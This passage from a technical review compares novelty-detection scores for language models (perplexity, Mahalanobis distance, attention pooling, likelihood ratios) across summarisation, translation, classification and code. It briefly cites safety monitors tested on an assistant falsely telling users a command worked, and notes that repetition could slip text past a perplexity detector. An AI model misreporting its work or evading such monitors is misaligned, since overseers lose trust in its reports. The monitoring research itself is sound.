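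Another cause, besides averaging, is that confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply, so the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.6. Its log-perplexity is 0.551. A second model answers 92% correctly and always assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.999. Its log-perplexity is 0.554, which is slightly worse.

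The paper shows a similar reversal in training. The researchers taught a Transformer to determine whether strings of up to 16 bits contain an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. Across these copies, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on new strings of familiar length, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

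These results concern the use of correct answers' perplexity to choose between models. A novelty monitor scores incoming text and has no correct answer to compare it with, so the theorem does not prove that such a monitor must fail. The theorem also does not give the length at which the effect begins in ordinary prose. But the mechanism is relevant to the meteorite report. If changing one token in a long input barely changes the model's later predictions, then replacing "gas explosion" with "meteorite" may have little effect on the probabilities of the sentences that follow.

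## Experiments on models trained for a single task

A model trained for one task has a definite set of familiar texts, so novelty is easier to define for it than for a general-purpose chatbot. Many experiments use such models, mainly summarisers, translators and classifiers. With summarisers and classifiers, embedding distance usually detects a large change, such as from news to chat, almost perfectly. Results for smaller changes depend heavily on the score and the task.

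### A summariser trained on BBC news

In 2022, Ren and colleagues further trained PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. They then gave it texts from five other collections. Two contained news, one from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and the other from 38 publications. The other three contained personal stories from Reddit, forum discussions and chat conversations. The researchers scored each set of texts by its overlap in word sequences with the training articles. Unseen BBC articles scored 7.3, the two news collections 6.2 and 5.3, and the other three 2.8 or less.

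They compared perplexity and Mahalanobis distance with a simple classifier, a logistic regression trained to tell the embeddings of BBC articles from those of web pages in C4, a very large crawl of the web. C4 also served as the background for relative Mahalanobis distance. The researchers did not train the classifier on the five test collections, although a broad sample of the web probably contains some news from other publishers. The AUROCs were:

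| Score | CNN and *Daily Mail* | 38 publications | Reddit stories | Forum posts | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input Mahalanobis distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |

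Perplexity detected far shifts fairly well but did worse than guessing on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. It tended to be slightly lower for these than for BBC articles. One possible reason is that a stock sentence such as "All images are copyrighted" is easy to predict word by word, even though it is useless as a summary. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, raised the AUROC only to 0.497 and took ten times as much computation.

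The embedding of the same output was much more informative than its perplexity. Plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944 on the output embeddings of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, against 0.651 on their input embeddings. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, differ greatly from the reference summaries written for BBC articles. A summariser can therefore assign low perplexity to an output that is very different from those it was trained on.

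The classifier and relative Mahalanobis distance are closely related. If the familiar and background embeddings have the same covariance matrix, the quadratic terms in the distances to the two sets cancel, leaving a linear function of the embedding, which is what logistic regression fits. In practice, the classifier was better at separating BBC articles from everything else, but its scores for other publishers' news largely overlapped with its scores for dialogue. Relative distance placed other publishers' news between BBC articles and dialogue, which suits a monitor that should accept other news but reject dialogue.

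### Replacing the average

Four years later, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment and confirmed how weak the older scores were on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.417, and input Mahalanobis distance had one of 0.690. (They left out the forum collection, which had been retracted.) Their own method, AP-OOD, is the attention pooling of the previous section. Its distance and weights are:

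d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z̄ⱼ − wⱼ·μⱼ)²

z̄ⱼ = Σₛ aₛⱼ zₛ, where aₛⱼ = exp(β wⱼ·zₛ) / Σₜ exp(β wⱼ·zₜ)

Here zₛ is the embedding of token s, and aₛⱼ is its weight in the jth average. The reference point μⱼ is the same kind of weighted average over all the tokens of the familiar texts. The number β controls how strongly the average favours tokens that align with wⱼ. When β is zero, all tokens count equally.

Suppose that in a 400-token article, wⱼ·zₛ is 6 for one token and 0 for the rest. The plain average is 0.015. With β = 1, the unusual token has a weight of about one half, and the pooled value is about 3.

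Training adjusts the vectors wⱼ so that familiar texts have small distances, and a penalty keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero. Training does not change the summariser. Because the vectors are learned from familiar texts, there is no guarantee that any of them will respond strongly to a particular novelty, such as the word "meteorite" in a report on a parliament.

On publisher changes, though, the improvement was large. The table gives the FPR95 of each method on input embeddings, which is the share of novel texts that pass as ordinary:

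| Method | CNN and *Daily Mail* | 38 publications | Reddit stories | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Deep SVDD, the best of the older methods here, trains a small network to map familiar embeddings close to a single point, then measures how far a new text's embedding is mapped from that point. Like the two distance methods above, it uses one averaged vector per text.

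AUROC and FPR95 can diverge widely, as they do here for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. On these articles, output perplexity had a lower AUROC than Mahalanobis distance and did worse than chance, yet 22% of them exceeded its threshold, compared with 8% for Mahalanobis distance. Perplexity was low for most of the articles but very high for a minority, so a monitor that acts only on extreme scores would have caught more of them with perplexity.

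To test whether the weighting caused the improvement, Hofmann and colleagues varied β. With β = 0, the FPR95 on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles was 97%. It fell to 11% at β = 0.25, then rose to 20%, 39% and 63% at β = 0.5, 1 and 2. They describe the method as relatively insensitive to β in this range. That description is reasonable for the far shifts, where the FPR95 stayed close to zero, but not for the nearest one. They chose β and the other settings by testing candidates on web pages from C4, so even this version, which they call unsupervised, needed some outside text.

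Much simpler methods also work when designers have a good sample of outside text. With 10,000 C4 pages available for training, the logistic regression of Ren and colleagues had an FPR95 of 1.8% on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, compared with 0.05% for AP-OOD and 63% for relative Mahalanobis distance. The fall from 74% to 13% is therefore an improvement among methods that do not train on outside examples. Such examples can be hard to collect, for instance when translating from a language with little text online.

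The researchers looked at which tokens the detector weighted most heavily in generated summaries, but found it hard to attribute a summary's novelty to any one token or small group of tokens. This suggests that much of the evidence for a change of source is spread across the text. A method that relies on many small differences may not do as well on a report with only one or two unusual words.

### Translation and the legal texts

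Translation is a harder test because each input is a single sentence, which provides less evidence than a whole article. Ren and colleagues trained a model to translate English into French on data from WMT15, a standard translation benchmark. They tested it on three other WMT sets, five specialised collections (law, medicine, the Koran, information technology and subtitles) and noisy comments from Reddit. Relative Mahalanobis distance on the inputs had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on every set except law. Output perplexity had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66, with more than half of the sets below 0.5.

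None of the scores detected the legal texts. The highest AUROC was 0.511, and relative distance tended to rate the legal texts more familiar than text of the kind the translator was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.389. Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in the vocabulary and found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in a sample of the training data. This was the highest share of any test set, compared with 45.4% for unseen sentences from the training source.

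The model also translated the legal texts better than unseen sentences from the training source. The translations scored 0.781 and 0.674 respectively on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1. Letting the legal texts through was therefore correct for a monitor meant only to stop bad translations.

Hofmann and colleagues found translation difficult too. AP-OOD had the best average results, but its FPR95 was 75% on input embeddings and 70% on output embeddings, so it missed most of the novel sentences. On the legal texts, no method had an AUROC above about 0.65. Training on 100,000 background sentences raised the AUROC on input embeddings from 0.785 to 0.980 for the Koran, but didn't help with the legal texts.

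Perplexity was competitive in this experiment. Its average FPR95 of 77% was better than that of every embedding method applied to the outputs except AP-OOD, and its average AUROC of 0.72 was about the same as that of Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to how much freedom each task leaves the model. A sentence has relatively few good translations, so uncertainty in a translation model probably means that the input is unfamiliar. A summarisation model can be uncertain simply because an article has many good summaries and the model could continue in several acceptable ways. The researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that more training data would not remove it.

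This explanation accounts for the difference between the two tasks, but not for the disagreement with Ren and colleagues, who also tested perplexity on translation. The AUROC for perplexity was 0.343 in the earlier study and 0.913 in the later one on information technology, and 0.359 and 0.913 on subtitles. Both teams trained a Transformer of the same standard size on the same benchmark, but the earlier team trained for two million steps and the later one for 100,000, with different optimisation methods. Longer training may have made the model confident on a wider range of sentences, but neither team tested this. Until someone does, it is unsafe to assume that perplexity will behave the same way in two translation models, even if they were trained on the same data.

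### Deciding when to withhold an output

A monitor that scores the input can stop a bad summary before the model writes it, which can save a lot of computing time. On a batch of 32 texts, Hofmann and colleagues found that AP-OOD took about 7 milliseconds, while the summariser took 35 seconds to generate the summaries. But withholding every output for a novel input would discard many good ones, so Ren and colleagues also tested whether novelty scores could predict output quality, a use they call selective generation.

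Paid raters scored 100 of the BBC-trained model's summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat. The summariser was only a little worse on the other publishers' articles, but a system that withheld every summary the classifier marked as novel would have withheld nearly all of their summaries, including many acceptable ones.

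Ren and colleagues then compared the summaries' rankings by each score with the raters' rankings. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation for perplexity was 0.256 on BBC articles, with the sign reversed so that a positive value indicates a useful score. It fell to 0.186 on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, 0.081 on Reddit stories and 0.068 on chat, so perplexity was least informative about quality on the datasets with the worst summaries.

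With all four collections pooled, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for relative Mahalanobis distance on the outputs. Adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two scores raised the correlation to 0.415, and a linear regression that also used the input distance raised it to 0.422. The classifier had been the best at detecting other publishers, but its correlation on the outputs was only 0.213. It put nearly everything from outside the BBC into one group, whether the summaries were good or bad.

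Relative distance on the inputs had a correlation of 0.336 with summary quality when the collections were pooled, but never above 0.133 within a single collection, and only 0.015 among BBC articles. The pooled correlation arose mostly because relative distance differed between collections, and summaries of chat were worse on average than summaries of news. The correlations within collections are imprecise, since each is based on only 100 ratings, but there is little sign that relative distance could be used to identify the BBC articles that the model would summarise badly.

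The combined score was a sensible basis for withholding outputs. When the researchers withheld summaries starting with the worst-scoring, those of Reddit stories and chat went first, and almost all summaries of news from the BBC, CNN and the *Daily Mail* remained until they had withheld about 30% of all outputs. At almost every withholding rate, the remaining summaries were of higher average quality than with perplexity alone. For translation, combining perplexity with input distance raised the pooled correlation with quality from 0.286 to 0.361.

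The approach did not transfer easily to general-purpose models. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) report in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that distances based on one averaged embedding per text had done much worse than trivial baselines at deciding which outputs to withhold. They instead compute a Mahalanobis distance for every generated token at every layer, then average the distances rather than the embeddings. Averaging distances would also solve the toy problem in the first section, because each strange token there lies off the line along which familiar tokens vary and would therefore have a large distance.

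Vazhentsev and colleagues also change the reference set, replacing the original training data with the tokens of responses that met a quality standard. They then fit a linear regression to predict response quality from the distances at all layers and the probability of the whole response. They tested the method on eleven datasets with two openly available models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and report substantial improvements over existing methods. However, the final score no longer measures novelty alone, because the regression uses graded answers to determine which distances go with mistakes.

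### Classifiers and the kind of shift

Experiments on classifiers have examined the kind of shift as well as its size. In 2021, Arora and colleagues used 14 pairs of familiar and novel datasets to compare the input perplexity of a GPT-2 model they had trained further with the confidence of a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification. Confidence is the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, and low confidence counts as a sign of novelty.

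Perplexity outperformed confidence on 11 of the 12 pairs that mainly involved a background shift. When the familiar texts were film reviews from the SST-2 dataset and the novel ones were Yelp reviews of businesses, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for confidence. The classifier's accuracy was 94.4% on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% on the film reviews, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall on the novel texts. Arora and colleagues conclude that when a shift is mainly in the background, building models that work across domains may be better than detecting the change.

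Confidence detected both semantic shifts better than perplexity did. For one of them, the researchers treated the five most common categories of HuffPost news items as familiar and the other 36 as novel. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.602, and confidence had an AUROC of 0.789. Even a detector trained on labelled examples of both groups, using only how often each word appeared in an item, reached just 0.720, so vocabulary alone did not separate the groups well. All the items came from the same publisher, so there was no change in house style for perplexity to detect.

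Perplexity and confidence both did badly on most of the challenge datasets, which other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. In one dataset, people had reversed the verdicts of film reviews with as few edits as possible. On these reviews, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 and confidence 0.637. Changing a few words reversed a review's meaning but hardly affected how predictable the text was.

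Other challenge sets tested natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one, the phrase "and true is true" appeared five times at the end of the first sentence. Although this repetition is unnatural, the altered examples usually had lower perplexity than normal ones and so appeared more familiar, with an AUROC of 0.196. On a set where the second sentence repeated the first with one word replaced by its opposite, the AUROC was 0.045. Repetition makes text easy to predict, so these results are examples in text of the entropy problem described in the previous section. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past a perplexity detector.

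A later refinement, from *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024), scores each input by the ratio of its likelihoods under the further-trained model and the original version. This is the background-model method of the previous section, with the original model as the background. The intuition is that the original model has broad knowledge of other kinds of text, so the comparison shows what the specialised version has learned about its own field. Many original models and their specialised versions are already available online, so the method often needs no extra training. The paper reports that it is effective at detecting near and far shifts, spam, and questions outside the field of a specialised question-answering system.

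Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) got much stronger results with embedding distance in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, whose subtitle calls pre-trained language models "near perfect" at out-of-domain detection. They used RoBERTa without further training. The familiar texts were posts from online discussion groups, and the novel ones came from seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions, news items and requests to a virtual assistant. With Mahalanobis distance, the FPR95 was 0% on six of the seven and 1.2% on the other. These datasets differ from the discussion posts in format and often in length, as well as in subject.

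Detection was worse when the novel items came from the same domain as the familiar ones. Uppaal and colleagues split the HuffPost collection into familiar and novel categories, much as Arora and colleagues had done. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.550, and it missed 94% of the novel items. Nearest-neighbour distance had a better AUROC of 0.816 but still missed 85%. In plots of the embeddings, familiar and novel items overlapped because the model had grouped texts by domain, which made them hard to separate by distance.

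Training RoBERTa further to recognise the familiar categories raised the AUROC to 0.877 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.925 for nearest-neighbour distance, and cut the share of novel items that passed to about 47% for both. The training had split the single cloud of news items into one cluster per category, which made novel items easier to distinguish.

The same training made the detector worse at noticing a change of domain. The untrained model had detected novel texts perfectly on seven datasets, but on one of these the best trained version missed 25% of them. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a trained classifier treats a text from another domain as if it belonged to a known class, and places it between the most similar clusters. Detection got worse as training continued, so they recommend stopping early. A designer therefore has to decide which kind of novelty matters more before choosing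 how to train the model.

It isn't clear that training on categories would help a model detect an unprecedented event. This training teaches the model to represent the differences between categories such as politics, sport and travel. The meteorite report would probably fall into an existing category, such as world news, and the training wouldn't teach the model to separate it from other items in that category.

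### What a change of publisher can stand in for

The BBC, CNN and the *Daily Mail* report many of the same kinds of event, so a detector that tells their articles apart must be using something other than the kind of event. In two of Ren and colleagues' examples, an article about a man who fled from the police into a creek and one about a potato crisp shaped like a skull, the summariser's output was "All images are copyrighted". Photo captions run into the text of both articles, and the one about the crisp also tells readers to scroll down for a video. These features are a more likely cause of the poor summaries than the events, although the researchers did not test this directly.

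They did examine where the score came from in another article, from the collection of 38 publications, by removing one sentence at a time and recomputing the novelty score. Tweets with emojis, copied along with the article, had raised the score, while the main text had lowered it. The detector had correctly found text that was foreign to BBC articles, but this text had nothing to do with whether the news was unusual.

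The HuffPost experiments are closer to the case of an unprecedented event because they hold the publisher constant. In those experiments, perplexity and plain Mahalanobis distance did only slightly better than guessing. Even this test may be too easy, because articles in a new category such as food or religion contain many distinctive words. The meteorite report contains very few, so it is more like the minimally edited film reviews.

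Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that good performance on particular datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect novel text, since most plausible novel inputs remain untested. None of these experiments compares reports from the same publisher and in the same style that differ only in whether anything like the event has happened before. If the BBC reported that a meteorite had struck a parliament, the article would have the BBC's usual layout, sentence structure and sourcing. The classifier that almost perfectly separated BBC articles from those of CNN and the *Daily Mail* might well classify it as an ordinary BBC article.

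## Experiments on general-purpose language models

A general-purpose model has no obvious set of familiar texts. Its developers rarely publish the training data. They also train the model in stages, so an argument on a web forum may resemble millions of the web pages used first but none of the example conversations used later. Researchers must decide what counts as novel before they can test whether a score detects it, and their choice affects the results.

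### Choosing what counts as familiar

Broad training weakens perplexity as a test of familiarity. Suppose that the training data mixes many sources, and that one of them supplies a share π of the texts. An ideal model of the mixture gives a text x from that source at least this probability:

p(x) ≥ π × p_source(x)

Here p_source is an ideal model of that source alone. The total negative log-probability of a text under the mixture is therefore at most log(1/π) higher than under p_source. If the source supplies one text in a thousand, the difference is at most 6.9 in natural logarithms, which raises the perplexity of a 400-token text by less than 2%. Real models learn rare sources less well than this, but the bound shows that a kind of text can be very rare in the training data and still have almost as low a perplexity as a specialised model would give it.

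Researchers can get around the difficulty either by testing a model whose training data is public and looking for text outside that data, or by measuring novelty against a reference set chosen by the model's operator. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) takes the second approach. It counts a text as out-of-distribution if it differs from the reference data for a particular deployment, whether or not the model's training data included similar text. For a banking assistant, a question about a lost suitcase is novel in this sense, although the underlying model was probably trained on thousands of complaints about lost luggage.

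An input's distance from such a reference set does not show whether the model can answer it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) fits Mahalanobis distances to each task's own training examples and recommends treating them as signals of familiarity rather than confidence in the response.

In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 further on simple arithmetic word problems. Meta, which developed Llama 2, has not published the model's original training data. The researchers counted other sets of problems as out-of-distribution if these exceeded the original model's abilities. This rule is workable, but a problem can be too hard for a model without being unfamiliar to it. A famous olympiad problem, for example, may appear on hundreds of websites.

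Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, wanted to test safety monitors on kinds of misbehaviour that were new to them. Such misbehaviour was hard to find for existing monitors, which are trained on very large safety datasets. The researchers therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted set that left out certain failures, such as an assistant falsely telling a user that a software command had worked. They acknowledge that some of these failures were not new to the underlying models, which were trained on much of the web, but argue that a monitor learns what counts as harmful mainly from its later training. On this benchmark, adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to a safety classifier raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%.

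### A model with public training data

Hofmann and colleagues took the first way round in an appendix to their paper on attention pooling. They used Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters, and treated its training data, a large public collection called the Pile, as familiar. The novel texts were posts from the message board 4chan, companies' annual reports, articles about long COVID, hospital records and posts from Twitter. The AUROCs were:

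| Score | 4chan | Annual reports | Long COVID | Hospital records | Twitter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.483 | 0.895 | 0.859 | 0.992 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.353 | 0.547 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.979 | 0.678 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.393 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.815 | 0.653 |
| AP-OOD | 0.880 | 0.681 | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.991 | 0.867 |

Perplexity did better than Mahalanobis distance on average, the reverse of the ranking in the same researchers' summarisation experiment, where perplexity averaged 0.638 and Mahalanobis distance on the inputs averaged 0.884. The reversal cannot be attributed to Pythia's general training alone, because the summarisation experiment used output perplexity and this one used input perplexity. The Pile is also a far more varied reference set than a collection of BBC articles.

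That variety may explain the strangest number in the table. An AUROC of 0.353 means that Mahalanobis distance rated a random 4chan post as more familiar than a random text from the Pile about 65% of the time. A formula that Saghir uses shows how this can happen. For any group of texts with mean embedding ν and covariance C, the average squared distance from the reference mean μ is

average MD = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C)

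The first term measures how far the group's centre lies from the centre of the reference texts, and the second measures how widely the group spreads around its own centre. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the reference texts average 0 + 768. If a foreign group's centre contributes 60 and its spread only 600, the group averages 660 and so appears more familiar than the reference texts, even though its centre is away from theirs. This is more likely with a varied reference set, because any single kind of text is narrow by comparison. Hofmann and colleagues do not report the two terms for 4chan, so this remains a possible explanation.

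Saghir did measure them in an experiment on hateful tweets, with ordinary tweets as the reference and a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B. The distance used nine features that describe how a text's representation changes from layer to layer. Its AUROC was 0.444, which means it tended to place hateful tweets closer to the reference than ordinary ones. The features did contain useful information, since a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of them reached 0.644. The centre of the hateful tweets was farther from the reference, but the tweets were more tightly grouped.

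Saghir then moved the hateful tweets' points away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the ordinary tweets, and the AUROC rose to 0.545. Matching the spread in the same way for spam messages, whose points were more spread out than those of ordinary messages, lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. An operator could not use this adjustment to improve detection, because it requires already knowing which texts are novel.

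Perplexity did no better than guessing on the annual reports, with an AUROC of 0.483. This may be because the reports use stock legal and financial wording, which is easy to predict. No other method did well on them, and even AP-OOD failed to flag 91% of the reports at the usual threshold.

AUROC and FPR95 diverged on the 4chan posts, as they did on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. AP-OOD had a much better AUROC than perplexity, but 88% of the posts passed its threshold, compared with 73% for perplexity.

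Of the texts tested, the articles on long COVID seem closest to describing an unprecedented event, since the Pile dates from 2020, when the condition had only just been named. On these articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.895, while Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.755, with 98% of the articles passing. But the AUROCs were similar for hospital records, at 0.859 and 0.757, even though those records report no new kind of event. Medical vocabulary and format could therefore account for most of both results. A better test would compare the articles with papers from the same journals on an older illness.

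We could infer little about crisis news even from that. A paper on a new condition repeats unfamiliar technical terms throughout, and each one can add to the perplexity, but the meteorite report has hardly any such terms.

Pythia-160M is also very small by current standards. A larger model would probably predict both the Pile and the outside texts better, but an experiment with only one model size cannot show whether the gap between them would widen or narrow.

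### Reference sets chosen by the operator

Most studies of larger models have used a reference set instead. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without further training. It represented each text by the embedding of its last token, the only one these models compute from the whole text. When the reference set was film-review sentences or newsgroup posts and the novel inputs came from other datasets, Mahalanobis and cosine distance both had AUROCs of at least 0.99 at every model size.

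Their near shifts came from CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a virtual assistant, sorted into 150 purposes, or "intents". Within the banking requests, they treated half of the intents as familiar and the rest as novel, so a request to transfer money might be familiar while a question about a balance might be novel. From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.896 to 0.951, and the share of novel requests that passed fell from 57% to 26%. For travel requests, the AUROC of cosine distance rose from 0.887 to 0.976, and the share that passed fell from 74% to 8%. The improvement with size was uneven, and on banking requests the model with 30 billion parameters did slightly worse on Mahalanobis distance than the one with 13 billion.

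Liu and colleagues recommend cosine distance and attribute its success to the shape of the embedding space. In older models such as BERT, the embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so the angle between any two texts is small and carries little information. LLaMA's embeddings point in more varied directions. This explanation is plausible, but before further training, cosine and Mahalanobis distance never differed by more than about two percentage points of AUROC. Cosine distance has a clearer advantage when reference examples are scarce. In one test with a single training example per class, it had an AUROC of 0.954 while Mahalanobis distance was at chance, probably because there were too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix.

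Uppaal and colleagues found a trade-off in RoBERTa, where training on categories made the model worse at detecting a change of domain. Liu and colleagues' results with LLaMA qualify this finding. Detection stayed more stable as training went on when they trained the model to write out the category's name instead of attaching a separate classifier to it.

The operator can also train a copy of the model further on the reference set and use the likelihood ratio between the copy and the original, as in Zhang's method. On near shifts, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this ratio had a higher AUROC than plain likelihood on all three datasets of requests to assistants: 0.994 versus 0.960 on ROSTD, 0.993 versus 0.912 on SNIPS and 0.917 versus 0.821 on CLINC150.

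CLINC150 remained hard, since 38% of the novel requests still went undetected. A competing method that also used the intent labels reached 0.982. Earlier work with GPT-2 had found that the ratio performed worse than another method. Zhang attributes the better results to larger models, but going from 7 to 13 billion parameters brought no further gain on CLINC150.

The ratio was much less dependable on questions put to specialised chatbots. With a model trained for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214 on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, meaning that these questions usually scored as more mathematical than real mathematics problems. Zhang therefore scored the model's answers as well. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, the model calculated a percentage of the states and concluded "The answer is: 30". The ratio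 for the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.739. For a model trained on legal text, however, the same ratio had an AUROC of only 0.392 on the SQuAD questions, while the ratio for the answer alone had an AUROC of 0.908. An operator would have to test several versions of the score on examples of the questions it is supposed to catch.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) asked whether the choice of detector matters less when models are better. They compared Mahalanobis distance with a new method, ReSCOPED, on 59 pairings of a model with a task. Only eight of the pairings involve language, and the rest involve images.

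ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the familiar embeddings. From this network it estimates the slope s of the log-density at an embedding z, and the total downward curvature κ, and computes

T(z) = ‖s‖² / κ

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s = −z and κ = d, so T is the squared distance from the mean divided by d, which is close to 1 for ordinary points. Like the typicality test for likelihoods, ReSCOPED flags any value of T that is rare among familiar texts, whether high or low.

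The image results support the paper's thesis well. On two difficult sets of images, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.707 and ReSCOPED averaged 0.614 with the smallest of three networks. With the largest, the averages were 0.887 and 0.882.

The evidence from language is more limited, covering BERT and three sizes of Qwen3 on two tests. One test uses CLINC150, and the other uses film-review sentences as the reference and texts from other collections as novel inputs. On CLINC150, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.791 with BERT to 0.856 with the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.903 with the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. On the film reviews, it was 0.965 with BERT and 0.951 with the largest Qwen3 model, so the newer model brought no improvement. ReSCOPED caught up as Qwen3 grew, rising from 0.764 to 0.949. The two detectors converge on these tasks, but two datasets and one family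 of modern models are limited evidence for a general rule about language.

All three studies used CLINC150, though they divided it differently:

| Study | Model | Score | Novel requests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA, 7 billion | Mahalanobis distance | Other banking intents | 0.896 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA, 65 billion | Mahalanobis distance | Other banking intents | 0.951 |
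| Zhang | Llama 2, 7 billion | Likelihood ratio | Outside the familiar intents | 0.917 |
| Barkley and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Mahalanobis distance | Outside the familiar intents | 0.856 |
| Barkley and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Mahalanobis distance | Outside the familiar intents | 0.903 |

These figures are respectable for requests of about a dozen words. However, requests with a new intent usually use different words from the familiar ones, such as "balance" instead of "transfer", and one such word is a large part of a short request.

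Barkley and colleagues also found that ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds of processing time with the largest Qwen3 model. It could score a request before the model began to answer. Scores based on only the first few words were unstable but became more stable as more of the request came in.

### The effect of length

Differences in text length can make a score look much better or much worse than it is. Zhang reports an AUROC of 0.008 for plain likelihood when newsgroup posts were familiar and film-review sentences were novel, which means the novel text almost always received the higher likelihood. The likelihood was that of the whole text, not an average per token. For example, if a 300-token post has an average negative log-probability of 3 per token and a 20-token sentence has an average of 5, their totals are 900 and 100. The sentence therefore has a much higher likelihood, even though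 the model predicts its tokens less well. When the novel texts were long film reviews from IMDB, the AUROC was 0.755. Perplexity would avoid this error because it divides the total negative log-probability by the number of tokens.

Dividing by length doesn't remove every effect of length, and distances can also depend on length. Saghir therefore compared novel and familiar texts only within groups of similar length. On text-message spam, the AUROC of one score based on the spread and drift of token embeddings fell from 0.919 to 0.530, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from length. On the same collection, the AUROC of the distance based on changes between layers changed little, from 0.828 to 0.848. Matching by length also changes which texts are in the test, and it kept only 30% of them for the second score.

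This casts doubt on a result of Zhang's for the same spam collection. Plain likelihood detected the spam with an AUROC of 0.960, better than the ratio's 0.866. Zhang attributes this to spammers' deliberate misspellings, which make spam unlike the natural language that the original model represents. Both models assign misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels most of the effect. But if spam messages are also longer than ordinary ones, their length alone would lower their total likelihood. The comparison did not match messages by length, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

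### Code, and changes over time

Programs are useful test material because researchers can change one property at a time and check whether the model still answers correctly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five fairly small models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, on seven programming tasks. They then tested the models on programs that differed from the training data in structure, vocabulary, author, period or programming language.

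The best result was an AUROC of 0.993 for detecting a change of programming language in code translation, using the negative log-likelihood of the correct translation as the score. Shi and colleagues call this score an offline diagnostic because a deployed monitor does not have the correct translation. Among scores that don't require it, the model's uncertainty about each token it generated did best on the same shift, with an AUROC of 0.847. The distance of the input's embedding from those of familiar inputs reached only 0.684.

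Changes over time were much harder to detect. The highest AUROC was 0.676, for embedding distance in a code-generation task where the software libraries had changed since training. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.532 on that task, even with the correct answer supplied. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar problems, the distance test also accepted 77% of the newer ones. The task had only 134 problems of each kind. In a separate task, classifying programs from different periods, nearest-neighbour distance performed best, with an AUROC of 0.574.

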